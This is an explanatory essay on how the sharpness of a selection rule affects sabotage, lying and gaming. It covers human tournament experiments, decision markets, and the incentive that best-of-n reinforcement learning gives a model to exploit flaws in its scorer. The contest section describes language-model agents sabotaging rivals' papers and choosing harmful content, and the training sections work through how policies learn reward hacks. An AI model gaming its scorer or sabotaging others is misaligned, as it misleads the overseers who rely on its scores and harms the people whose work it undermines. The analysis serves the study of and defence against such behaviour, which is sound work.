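Many people refrain from sabotage even when it pays. *Nice guys don't always finish last* cites an experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues in which only about half of the participants who could sabotage others did so, although sabotage was the equilibrium strategy.

### Lying about one's own results

In *Honesty in tournaments*, Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014) had pairs of players roll a die in private and compete on the numbers they reported. The researchers varied the gap between the prizes, and players were more honest when it was small.

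The number of rivals seems to matter less. In *How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008), changing the size of the tournament had virtually no effect on behaviour, including sabotage, as their model had predicted.

Cartwright and Menezes (2014), in *Cheating to win*, varied the intensity of competition within a group. Their model predicts that people misreport most when competition is moderately intense and little when it is weak or very strong, and their experiment supported this. Similarly, under soft selection, a competitor who is one point behind gains most from a small inflation at an intermediate λ. If adding noise works like reducing the intensity of competition, softening a very sharp contest could increase lying before reducing it.

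Dutcher and colleagues compared a two-person contest with a piece rate, where pay depends only on one's own reported output. This changes more than sharpness, because it also removes the rival. They had people solve maths problems and report their own scores, and found very little lying under the piece rate and a great deal among people assigned to the contest, especially those with lower ability. In their model, the contest adds an incentive to lie that depends on how likely a slightly higher report is to overtake the rival's. Noise in selection would weaken this extra incentive, but they did not test that.

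Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, also found more dishonesty when they imposed a winner-takes-all tournament, though Dutcher and colleagues describe the difference as very small. Half of the problems in that experiment had no solution, so frustrated participants may have felt entitled to lie under either scheme.

What people expect of their rival may matter as much as the prize. In an experiment, the economist Marie Claire Villeval and coauthors found more lying in a tournament than under a piece rate only if both players could cheat. Dutcher and colleagues found that people lied more when they believed others were lying. The incentives in Wu and Bayer's model run the other way, because cheating gains less against a cheat than against an honest rival. People may lie partly because they fear losing to a liar, and a softer rule would reduce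 that fear only if they trusted it to limit the liar's advantage.

Removing the rival does not always reduce lying. *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* compared three pay schemes in a word game: a piece rate, a tournament, and a bonus for reaching a fixed target. The target produced significantly more false claims than either of the other schemes, while honest output was about the same under all three. A target is a sharp, known cutoff, so people can tell exactly how much they need to add to their true score, whereas in a tournament they have to guess what the rival will report.

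### How far prize results apply to noise

When rivals are tied and the amount of gaming is small, narrowing the prize gap has the same effect as making the rule noisier. The results on prize gaps are therefore some evidence that noise would reduce sabotage and lying, but the two changes can differ in several ways.

If a cheater's only punishment is losing the prize, a smaller prize reduces the gain from cheating and the punishment equally, so the audit rates in the table above hold for a prize of any size. Those rates fall steeply as the contest gets noisier, so noise could deter cheating where a smaller prize would not. But when cheating raises output a lot, a smaller prize reduces the gain more than noise does. If cheating doubles output, halving the prize halves the gain, while halving the decisiveness from 10 to 5 reduces it by only 6%.

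People may also object to randomness itself. Gill, Prowse and Vlassopoulos (2012), in *Cheating in the workplace*, found that workers who were paid random bonuses cheated more and were no more productive. They suggest that the workers were reacting to a pay scheme that seemed unfair. The workers were not in a contest, so the study did not test sharpness. But contestants might react the same way to a selection rule that passes over the best score, particularly if nobody explains why.

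A direct test would keep the prizes fixed, vary the noise and measure cheating, and none of these experiments did so. Two others varied noise or sharpness but measured only effort. In *Three-player round-robin tournaments in the lab*, Lauber, March and Sahm compared matches run as lottery contests, where more effort improves the odds, with all-pay auctions, where the highest effort always wins. Theory predicts a difference in how hard people compete, but they found no significant one. In *Asymmetric shocks in contests*, Song and Houser (2023) changed the shape of the distribution of luck and also found no significant difference in average effort, as theory predicts when the prizes are set optimally.

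The first null result weakens the case that noise deters cheating. If people do not work less hard when the selection rule gets softer, they may not cheat less either. But cheating, unlike effort, brings a risk of punishment and feelings of guilt, so it could respond differently.

### Contests between language-model agents

Recent experiments with language models have not varied sharpness either, but they show misconduct that incentives explain poorly. In *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), 50 agents running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed papers over 10 rounds and could sabotage rivals' papers. Ten of the agents each belonged to one of two rings, whose members could favour one another's papers. In two versions of the simulation, ring members took 75% and 80% of their chances to sabotage outsiders, compared with 12% and 20% for other reviewers. Those outside the rings sabotaged about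 as often as reviewers in simulations without rings. Ring members gain when outsiders' papers fail, but the researchers found more sabotage than this incentive accounts for.

In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for points by choosing content to post on forums, and each could see the others' standings. Agents above the middle of the ranking chose the most harmful category 37.2% of the time, and those below it 37.8%, so falling behind did not make them behave worse. Penalties did not deter them either. Nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so most of this behaviour was not successful gaming. A softer rule works by making misconduct less rewarding, but these agents persisted even though misconduct was already losing them points.

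## What does a policy learn when it is trained to be selected?

A prompted agent may ignore its incentives, as the agents that kept losing points did, but training changes the model itself. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible outputs. In reinforcement learning, a program samples outputs, credits each one according to a reward, and adjusts the model so that outputs with more credit become more likely. Wahi points out that keeping high-scoring outputs more often can be enough to concentrate probability on a scorer's mistakes. The model doesn't need to want to win or know that the scorer has a flaw.

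### Selection after training and during training

Developers can combine training and selection in three ways, and only one makes the sharpness of the selection rule part of what the model learns.

The simplest approach is to apply the selection rule only after training, as Khalaf and colleagues did with soft best-of-n. The generator stays the same, so an exploit it rarely attempts remains rare. If it attempts an exploit in 1% of its outputs and one attempt in five fools the scorer, best-of-16 returns a successful exploit about 3% of the time.

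Developers can also train the model on each output's own score, regardless of which output would have won. The policy still adapts to the scorer and can learn to game it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models trained on the verdicts of two AI judges, one that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the outcome depended on how common exploits were at the start. When their starting share was 0.5, the verifier accepted more outputs as training went on, but fewer were correct. When it was 0.1, acceptance and correctness both rose throughout.

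In selected-score training, the program samples several outputs, applies the selection rule, and uses the winner's score as the reward. Each output gets credit for how much it improves the winning score. This credit depends on the output's chance of winning, so the pool size n and the sharpness λ both affect what the model learns. At λ = 0, the winner is a random output, so selected-score training has the same objective as training on each output's own score.

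### What best-of-n rewards

Let F be an output's score percentile, from 0 to 1, and suppose that training slightly raises the score of outputs at that percentile. The change affects the winning score only if such an output wins, so it counts in proportion to how much likelier best-of-n makes that output. From the density given earlier, the improvement has a weight of

n × F^(n−1),

compared with a weight of 1 when the model trains on each output's own score. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give the same expression.

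| Score percentile | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 90th | 1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 99th | 1 | 3.9 | 13.8 |

With 16 draws, only improvements to outputs above the 83rd percentile count for more than they would in own-score training. Making a median output slightly better or much worse has almost no effect on the training objective. Training therefore favours a policy whose outputs vary widely, provided that some of them score very high.

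Real training programs have to estimate these weights from a limited batch. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) do this by considering every possible group of k answers in the batch. With eight answers and k = 4, there are 70 groups. The top answer wins in 35 of them, the next four win in 20, 10, 4 and 1, and the bottom three win in none.

### When an unreliable exploit pays

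Suppose an honest answer always scores 0.7. An attempted exploit is always worthless, but it scores 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. One attempt scores 0.2 on average, so own-score training favours honesty. If all n outputs are attempts, the best of them scores 1 − 0.8ⁿ on average. This is 0.67 for n = 5 and 0.74 for n = 6, so a policy that always attempts the exploit has a higher average top score than one that is always honest when n is 6 or more.

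A policy can also mix the two, and then the exploit pays much sooner. When the pool contains an honest answer, a failed attempt costs nothing because the honest answer wins. If the policy attempts the exploit with probability m, the expected winning score for n of 2 or more is

1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.2m)ⁿ − 0.7 × (0.8m)ⁿ.

Near m = 0, this rises at a rate of 0.06n. Training therefore pushes even a completely honest policy towards the exploit once n reaches 2, provided the policy sometimes tries it.

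| Samples n | Winning score if every output is an attempt | Share of attempts that maximises the winning score | Chance that a successful exploit wins at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 13% | 5% |
| 6 | 0.74 | 69% | 59% |
| 16 | 0.97 | 89% | 96% |

When a generator attempted an exploit in 1% of its outputs and selection was applied only after training, best-of-16 returned a successful exploit about 3% of the time. If the generator is instead trained on the score of the selected output under the same rule, the rate of successful exploits among selected outputs approaches 96%.

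Soft selection can reverse the incentive to game the scorer. In this example, with 16 samples and λ = 1, a pool of only gaming attempts has an average winning score of about 0.39, well below the 0.7 of an honest pool. Adding a single attempt to an otherwise honest pool also lowers the average, because soft selection sometimes picks a failed attempt. A first attempt raises the average only when λ exceeds about 2.35.

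Softer selection during training helps mainly against exploits that usually fail but score very high when they work. It does not protect against a reliable exploit. If an exploit always scored 0.8, training would favour it over an honest answer that scores 0.7 at every λ, including zero.

Economists have studied a similar incentive in contests between people. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models contestants who choose how hard to work and how much risk to take. Under a standard tournament, they took a lot of risk and made little effort. In Lazear and Rosen's model, extra effort is worthwhile because it can decide a near tie, and risk makes near ties rarer. Hvide's remedy was to reward the contestant whose output came closest to a moderate target, so that an extreme result no longer won. The comparison with language models is imperfect, because Hvide's contestants are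 rivals, while the outputs of one policy share a reward. A contestant whose gamble fails loses the prize, but a policy can gamble with most of its outputs and keep a few honest ones in case the gambles fail.

### What researchers have found

Several groups have trained language models for use with best-of-n selection. Most wanted better answers and did not test for gaming. Some took the reward from the scorer and others from ground truth.

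Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, separated selection from reward. In their main method, a learned verifier picked one of several answers to a maths problem, but the reward depended on whether that answer was correct. If the verifier selected a wrong answer, that answer earned no reward. With 32 samples, the accuracy of the selected answer rose from 26.8% to 30.8%, and that of a single answer rose from 22% to 26%. Ordinary training on the verifier's score did poorly, which the researchers attributed to reward hacking.

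Training worked best with 32 samples, the largest number tested. Sharper selection therefore did not lead to worse answers when the winner's reward was its true quality. This method requires someone to check the selected answers during training. That is easy for maths problems with known solutions, but the developer may be unable to do it for essays or business plans.

Balashankar and colleagues instead trained on a reward model's scores. They converted each score to a percentile among 100 answers from the original model, then applied an exponential function that favoured the highest percentiles. When the final answer was the best of four, their method beat the strongest alternative by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarisation.

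The researchers used a larger model to judge these results, so they measured quality separately from the training score. But the judge was trained on the same human preference datasets as the reward model, and it matched human choices only about 77% of the time. If both models picked up the same flaw from that data, a policy that exploited it would appear to have improved. The researchers also did not train with a range of λ values to test whether sharper selection widened the gap between score and quality.

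Bagirov and colleagues trained a model to write code, rewarding it for the share of unit tests it passed. They also used unit tests to evaluate it on the original benchmark and four others. Success on new problems is evidence of real skill, but these tests cannot detect faulty code that passes them.

In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained five versions of a model together. Each version gives one answer, and the group succeeds if any answer is correct. On Sudoku puzzles, the group succeeded 80.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for five answers from a single policy. The versions specialised without any explicit reward for being different. Exactly one version solved the puzzle 44% of the time, and all five solved it only 6% of the time.

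The reward here was correctness, so specialisation helped. With a flawed scorer, the same method could produce members that specialise in gaming it. In the worked example, the best group of five has four members that attempt the exploit and one that stays honest. Its average winning score is 0.88, and a successful exploit wins 59% of the time.

### The same incentive helps when the verifier is sound

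Rewarding rare high scores is useful when the scores are deserved. Ordinary reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike. When Bagirov and colleagues trained a coding model in the usual way, its chance of solving a contest problem in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Their own method, which rewards the best of several answers, was tested on a set of basic Python problems. It raised the average score of the best of 128 answers from 0.619 to 0.710, and the average score of a single answer from 0.070 to 0.146.

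*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines why training a model to succeed at least once in k attempts can reduce its accuracy on a single attempt. The two goals may agree on any one prompt, but the model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that helps on some can hurt accuracy on others. A developer who will show users only one answer may therefore lose accuracy by training for the best of many.

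Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, came closest to varying λ in training. Their objective is

(1/β) × log of the average of exp(β × reward).

When β is near zero, this objective is the average reward, and as β grows it approaches the highest reward. It weights each output by exp(β × reward), as soft selection does. In a test with 100 possible actions, the policy started near an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1. The policy stayed at 0.6 when β was below 4 and found the best action when β was 4 or more. Very large values of β slowed learning. The researchers also varied β on language models solving maths problems, where the reward was correctness.

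If the action worth 1 had been an exploit, the same result would be a reason to prefer a low β. A sharper objective helps the policy move from a decent solution to a rare one that scores higher, whether or not the rare one is any good. In the worked example, this objective starts to favour the exploit when β reaches about 5.3.

The evidence on exploration is mixed. *RiskPO* (2025) reports that a risk-averse objective, which puts more weight on poor results, also kept models from becoming overconfident too early and extended the range of problems they could solve. Developers may therefore get some of the diversity without rewarding extreme scores.

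The case for sharp training is strongest when only one success matters and a program can check it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) kept training a model on a single research problem for 50 steps of 512 attempts each. The paper notes that such a policy can have a very low average reward as long as it beats the best known solution once. The method improved a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced a program for graphics chips that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. In the mathematical problems, each solution is an object that certifies its own bound, so an undeserved high score is unlikely.

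### How training can offset a soft rule

When the reward model has no upper limit, a policy in training, like any other proposer, can overcome a soft rule with a fixed λ by widening the gaps between scores. Suppose the exploit in the worked example scores 3 when it succeeds. One attempt still averages only 0.6, so own-score training still favours the honest option, which scores 0.7. But with 16 samples at λ = 1, the winning score in a pool of exploit attempts averages about 2.3, so the rule no longer discourages the exploit, even though λ is unchanged.

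The gap can also widen from below. In a very large pool, making an output with score s slightly more likely changes the expected winning score in proportion to

exp(λs) × (s − J),

where J is the current expected winning score. Outputs that score below J do harm, but the worst is one that scores J − 1/λ, since it is poor and still wins fairly often. At λ = 10 and J = 0.7, an output scoring 0.6 does about 58 times as much harm as one scoring 0. Training can therefore improve the winning score by turning near misses into obvious failures, which makes selection among the remaining outputs effectively sharper.

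Capping the scores stops the first of these effects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that also give diminishing returns at high values. Balashankar and colleagues use percentiles, which also cap the scores. If the original model always gives the honest answer, that answer ties with its reference set and gets 0.5, while a successful exploit gets 1 whether its raw score is 1 or 300. Soft selection at λ = 1 then favours honesty again. The top-score rule, however, still favours gambling on the exploit, because a success still outscores the honest answer.

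Percentiles have drawbacks too. A genuine breakthrough gets no more credit than an answer that barely beats the reference set. Once every output beats that set, they all get the same score, so the scores can no longer guide training.

Balashankar and colleagues also tested whether percentiles make a reward model more robust. They added a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred answers in the training data, then added the same phrase to the worse answers in the test data. The reward models with percentile scores stayed more accurate. The reason is unclear, since converting scores to percentiles does not normally change which of two answers to the same prompt ranks higher. The test measured the reward model's accuracy, not the behaviour of a policy trained against it.

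Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust the sharpness for each group of attempts, using a rule that *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) sets out in full. The program chooses β so that the exponential weights diverge from equal weights by log 2, as much as a uniform draw from the top half does. Multiplying every score by ten then has no effect, because β falls to a tenth. In a group of 64, no attempt can get more than about 31% of the weight, however far ahead it is. But when all the scores are close together, β rises until small differences matter. This helps when real improvements get harder to find, but it would also give more weight to tiny exploits.

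Repeating a soft selection rule can make it act like a sharp one, even when scores are bounded. Some developers train a model to imitate the selected outputs, then sample from the new model and select again. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows that repeated exponential updates add up unless something keeps the model close to its original version. Ten rounds at λ = 1 lead to the same distribution as one round at λ = 10. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs were exploits, that share would rise to about 9% after those ten rounds and 91% after a thousand. Best-of-n also compounds, so four rounds of imitating the best of two are equivalent to one round of best-of-16.

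In repeated training of this kind, λ sets how fast the policy moves towards the highest scores, and the number of rounds sets how far it goes. A penalty for diverging from the original model limits the total movement, but it can fail when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied λ during training and measured how much the policy exploited the scorer. Chow and colleagues varied the sharpness but rewarded correct answers, and Jiang and colleagues did much the same with β. The studies that tracked exploitation during training trained the policy on each output's own score, so they had no selection rule to vary.

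In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their answers on problems where an exact checker could score every explanation. Training on the exact score raised performance on unseen problems from 0.731 to 0.871. The researchers then trained models on deliberately flawed versions of the checker, while still measuring true quality with the exact one. Three kinds of flaw were harmful and a fourth was not, but the flawed scores alone didn't show which were which. The models exploited a flaw when the checker gave too much credit for something they could already do.

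To test soft selection, researchers could train copies of one model, each with a different λ, on the score of the output selected from 16 samples per problem. They would plant two flaws in the scorer, one that reliably gives a small bonus and one that rarely gives a large bonus. Using the exact checker, they would record how often the model attempts each exploit, how often outputs using that exploit are selected, and how good the selected outputs really are. They would then apply every selection rule to every trained model, to separate what the model learned from the effect of the rule on a given set of samples.

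Experimenters would also have to compare the models both at equal true quality and after equal numbers of steps, because a soft rule might reduce exploitation only by slowing all learning. Running each version with both raw scores and percentiles would show whether the policies offset a low λ by widening the gaps between raw scores. If the models behave as in the worked example, they would learn the reliable exploit at every λ and the rare one only when selection is sharp.

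## Why do advisers have a reason to mislead a selector who always follows the best forecast?

Advisers in a decision market have a reason to steer the selector's choice because it determines which of their forecasts earn them money, even though they are not competing to be selected.

### Paying for honest forecasts

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. Suppose an adviser believes that a software developer has a 70% chance of finishing a project on time. If the payment equals the probability the adviser gave to the actual outcome, a report of r earns 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) on average. This average rises with r, so the adviser does best by reporting 100%. The logarithmic rule instead pays the logarithm of that probability. The average is 0.7 log r + 0.3 log(1 − r), which is highest at the honest report, r = 0.7. A scoring rule is proper if an honest report earns at least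 as much on average as any other, and strictly proper if every other report earns less on average.

A prediction market can use such a rule to pay many advisers. It opens with a starting forecast, which anyone may replace. After the outcome, each adviser receives the score of their forecast minus the score of the one before it. Someone who believes 70% and moves the forecast there from 60% expects to gain 0.022. Someone who changes nothing earns nothing, and someone who makes the forecast worse can expect to lose money. The sponsor's total payment depends only on the improvement from the first forecast to the last, however many advisers take part. Many markets do this by having people trade contracts, with the price as the forecast.

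The economist Robin Hanson proposed the decision market in 1999. In it, the selector runs one prediction market per option, chooses the option with the best forecast, and cancels the other markets without paying anyone.

### A lie that costs nothing

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who must hire one of two developers, A and B. The markets give A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An adviser believes the right figures are 70% for A and 80% for B.

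If this adviser reports last and is honest, A's forecast rises to 70%, but B stays ahead and the manager hires B. The market for A is cancelled, so the adviser gets nothing for improving A's forecast. If the adviser also lowers B's forecast to 69%, the manager hires A, and the adviser expects to earn 0.022 under the logarithmic rule. The adviser is not penalized for the false forecast because nobody will ever see how B would have done. The manager gets a 70% chance of success when 80% was available.

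An adviser with bad news about the favourite also has a reason to mislead. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing whether to invest in solar or wind energy. Market forecasts put solar's chance of making a profit at two thirds and wind's at two fifths, but an adviser believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the adviser says so, the company switches to wind and pays nothing for the warning. If the adviser also claims that wind has no chance, the company stays with solar and the adviser earns money for predicting its likely failure.

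In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if the selector in a decision market always takes the top forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best strategy for every adviser.

They also showed that a single adviser can have a reason to lie when there is no earlier forecast to improve on. In their example, retold in Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), one option succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest adviser gets an average score of −0.69, because the better option is equally likely to succeed or fail. If the adviser instead claims that the better option succeeds only 20% of the time, the selector takes the worse option, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the adviser's average score rises to −0.56. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike removes this kind of incentive.

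### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring rule can make honesty strictly best in a decision market if and only if the selector's rule has full support, meaning that every option always has some chance of being chosen.

To see why full support is necessary, suppose some set of final forecasts gives option K no chance of being chosen, and two advisers disagree only about K. Since nobody will test K, any given report earns both advisers the same amount on average. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both because their beliefs differ.

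Full support becomes sufficient once the selector adds inverse-probability payment, which multiplies an adviser's score on the chosen option by one over that option's chance of being chosen. If option a has probability d(a), the adviser's expected payment is

sum over all a of d(a) × [1/d(a)] × (expected score on a) = sum over all a of (expected score on a).

Because the probabilities cancel, advisers expect the same payment as if the selector took every option and scored every forecast, so they gain nothing by changing the odds that an option is chosen.

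Suppose the manager hires the favourite 90% of the time and the other developer 10% of the time. An honest adviser leaves B as the favourite. The manager then hires A one time in ten, but the score on A counts tenfold when that happens, so the adviser still expects 0.022. Lowering B's forecast to 69% again earns the adviser 0.022 on A, but it now loses 0.031 on B, because the manager sometimes hires B and the false forecast then lowers the adviser's score.

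| Adviser's reports | Top-score rule, ordinary payment | Favourite 90% of the time, ordinary payment | Favourite 90% of the time, inverse-probability payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 70%, B 80% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| Manipulated: A 70%, B 69% | 0.022 | 0.016 | −0.009 |

Chen and colleagues compare the selector to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others. They will prepare evenly only if any question might be graded and the less likely ones count for more when they are.

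### A soft rule with ordinary payments

As the middle column of the table shows, randomness alone doesn't make honesty the adviser's best strategy. A gentler rule doesn't guarantee it either. Suppose the manager applies soft selection to the forecast chances of success, measured from 0 to 1, and pays ordinary scores. At λ = 5, honest forecasts lead the manager to hire B 62% of the time, but the adviser does slightly better by reporting about 71% for A and 79% for B. A small lie lowers the adviser's expected score in proportion to the square of the lie, while the benefit of shifting the odds grows in direct proportion to the lie. Some small lie therefore always benefits an adviser who expects to earn more on one option than on the other.

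At λ = 10, the adviser's best lie is much larger. Claiming that B has only a 4% chance of finishing on time makes the manager hire A about 99.9% of the time. The adviser would lose heavily if the manager hired B and B succeeded, but this now happens so rarely that the lie earns 0.019 on average, compared with 0.006 for honesty.

A plain lottery makes ordinary payments safe because no forecast can change the odds, but the manager then ignores the forecasts. A draw from the top half fails even with inverse-probability payment, because the manager never tries the options in the bottom half.

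### What rare tests cost

In theory, the manager could hire the favourite 99.9% of the time and still get honest forecasts. The random choice would lower the chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points in this example, but payments on the other developer would have to be a thousand times as large. The honest adviser who raised the forecast for A from 60% to 70% would usually receive nothing. If the manager did hire A, the adviser would receive 154 if A finished on time and owe 288 if not. The adviser's average payment would still be 0.022.

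The manager faces large payments too. Chen and colleagues show that the manager's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance of choosing any option approaches zero. A manager with a fixed budget must therefore give each option a minimum chance, equal to the largest unscaled payment on that option divided by the budget. The largest such payment on A is 0.154, so a manager with a budget of 10 would have to give A at least a 1.5% chance. The favourite can have the remaining probability.

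*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes that advisers buy contracts in advance, so they can never owe more than the purchase price. If the option is chosen and succeeds, each contract pays 1 divided by the probability of choosing that option. With a 0.1% chance of hiring A, a contract bought for 0.60 would pay 1,000 if the manager hired A and A finished on time. An adviser who believes A has a 70% chance of success expects to gain 0.10 per contract, but loses the whole 0.60 in all but about 7 cases out of 10,000. The manager still has to cover the rare large payments, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

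The theorem also assumes that advisers care only about their average payment. Advisers who dislike risk might not take part in such a market, and others might misjudge the value of rare, large payments. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows that people who overweight or underweight some probabilities will misreport their beliefs even under an ordinary proper scoring rule.

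The manager must also follow through on choosing at random. Once the forecasts are in, hiring the weaker developer looks like a pointless mistake, and Chen and colleagues call a promise to do so "simply not credible". If advisers expect the manager to hire the favourite, they have the same reason to lie as under the top-score rule. The manager can set the odds after seeing the final forecasts, but advisers must trust that every option will have a real chance and that the payments will match the odds. The payments depend on the exact probability of each choice, which Hudson notes people may not know.

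Random choice is easier to accept when a wrong pick does little harm. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to rate the credibility of about 3,000 social science publications. Researchers planned to retest only about 250 of the findings. In an ordinary prediction market, traders might concentrate on the studies they expected to be retested. If the forecasts also guided the choice of studies, traders could manipulate prices to get their most profitable forecasts tested. Liu and colleagues therefore included a decision market with a random selection rule. At worst, random selection here means paying to retest a study that nobody doubted.

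### Giving the adviser a share

A selector who wants to keep the top-score rule can pay advisers for good results instead of accurate forecasts. For example, the energy company could offer one adviser a percentage of the profit and follow that adviser's recommendation. The adviser then wants the more profitable project to go ahead, and the company never has to take the worse one on purpose.

*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that selling such shares can also reveal how good the adviser expects the result to be. Suppose each share pays 1 if the new developer finishes on time, and the price starts at zero and rises by 0.01 with each share. An adviser who recommends B and thinks B has an 80% chance of finishing on time will buy 80 shares, stopping when the price reaches 0.80, and expects a profit of about 32. Recommending A would lead to 70 shares and a profit of about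 24.5. The adviser therefore recommends B, and the manager can infer from the number of shares how likely the adviser thinks success is.

This method elicits less information than a decision market with full support. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a selector who always follows the recommendation can reward honest reports only about the recommended option's expected value. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would lead advisers to favour predictable options. For instance, the quadratic rule, another strictly proper scoring rule, gives an honest forecaster an average score of 1 for an option that is certain to turn out badly, but only 0.25 for a better option with four equally likely outcomes.

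Shares can also pay advisers for information that the selector already has. The adviser in the example would expect to earn 32 even if everyone already knew that B had an 80% chance. That adviser would earn nothing in a market that pays for improvements to the forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each adviser's payment in advance, according to how much the selector expects to learn from them.

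With several advisers, none of them can be allowed to profit from failure. This rules out short-selling, or betting that a share will fall in value, because a short-seller would want the manager to hire the worse developer. The selector also has to measure the value of the result. Hudson notes that this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the result changes what the selector wants or its ability to report honestly.

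### Scoring forecasts against something else

Another approach is to pay for forecasts of something that the selector will observe whichever option it chooses. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes using the selector's own private information. Suppose the manager has given both developers a short test and kept the results secret. A developer who would finish the project on time passes with probability two thirds, and one who would be late passes with probability one third. These signals are as accurate as those in the paper's simulations. The advisers forecast the test results and the manager pays them according to those results, so the choice of developer has no effect on their pay.

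If an adviser thinks A has a 70% chance of finishing on time, the honest forecast that A passed the test is 1/3 + 0.70/3, or about 57%. The manager can reverse this calculation to recover the 70%, combine it with the test result and hire the better candidate every time. But the test is a noisy measure of the developer's performance, so accurate forecasts of it earn less. Raising A's forecast by the equivalent of going from 60% to 70% earns 0.002 on average, about a tenth as much as before. The manager would need to pay about ten times as much per point to give the same incentive.

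The advisers must not know the test results, and they must trust the manager to report them truthfully. If the manager has no test results, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profit in return for their private information, and scoring the others against it. That adviser must not trade in the market or collude with those who do. In a third version, the manager gets this information from two advisers and checks their reports against each other. The manager also compares their answers over many similar tasks to penalise those who agree blindly.

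Hudson's method makes advisers compete by paying each one their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. The selector considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option that looks best. Suppose two advisers both know that the true chances are 70% for A and 80% for B. If one claims 69% for B and the other is honest, the selector still picks B, and the liar expects to lose 0.031 to the honest adviser. If both claim 69%, either can gain 0.031 by switching to the truth. Exaggerating A's chances doesn't help either, because an adviser who gets A picked by claiming 90% expects to lose 0.154 to an honest rival.

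Under this method, the selector chooses the best option in every equilibrium. Forecasts for the rejected options may still be inaccurate, though advisers have no reason to distort them. Hudson's proofs assume that all advisers have the same information, and extending them to advisers who know different things is still an open problem.

### Advisers who trade twice or care who wins

The guarantee from full support and inverse-probability payment applies to each report separately. An adviser who can report more than once may first give a false forecast, let others follow it, and then earn money by correcting the error. Ordinary prediction markets have the same weakness. In theory, prices still eventually reflect everyone's information if what each adviser knows about one option reveals nothing about the other options. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when it does reveal something,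 which is probably common. For example, news about electricity prices would affect the expected profits of both solar and wind.

The guarantee also assumes that advisers don't care which option the selector takes, apart from its effect on their scores. A friend of developer A might accept a worse score to get A the job. Reporting about 75% for both developers, with A slightly ahead, makes A the favourite with the smallest loss of score. Under inverse-probability payment, this lowers the adviser's score by 0.013 compared with honesty, however often the manager hires the favourite. If the manager hires the favourite 90% of the time, the lie raises A's chance of being hired from 10% to 90%, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values A's hiring at more than about 0.017 in score units.

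A softer rule reduces the incentive to lie. If the manager hired the favourite only 60% of the time, the same lie would raise A's chance of being hired from 40% to 60%, and would benefit only an adviser who valued A's hiring at more than about 0.067. Paying four times as much for accuracy would give the manager similar protection without softening the rule.

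## What happened when people traded under random and top-score rules?

The theory of decision markets assumes that advisers will find a profitable lie whenever there is one. Researchers have tested this by paying people to trade in small decision markets. Some markets always selected the option with the best forecast, while others selected partly at random. Random selection did not clearly make the forecasts more honest, and in one experiment it led to almost twice as many wrong decisions.

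### Lone traders who knew the answer

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports an experiment with 398 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person traded alone in two markets, one for each of two urns. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black, and the price in its market represented the chance of drawing a black ball. A computer program selected an urn, with the goal of drawing a black ball. The traders knew exactly how many black balls each urn held, so if a final price was wrong, the trader had either made a mistake or deliberately misstated the chance.

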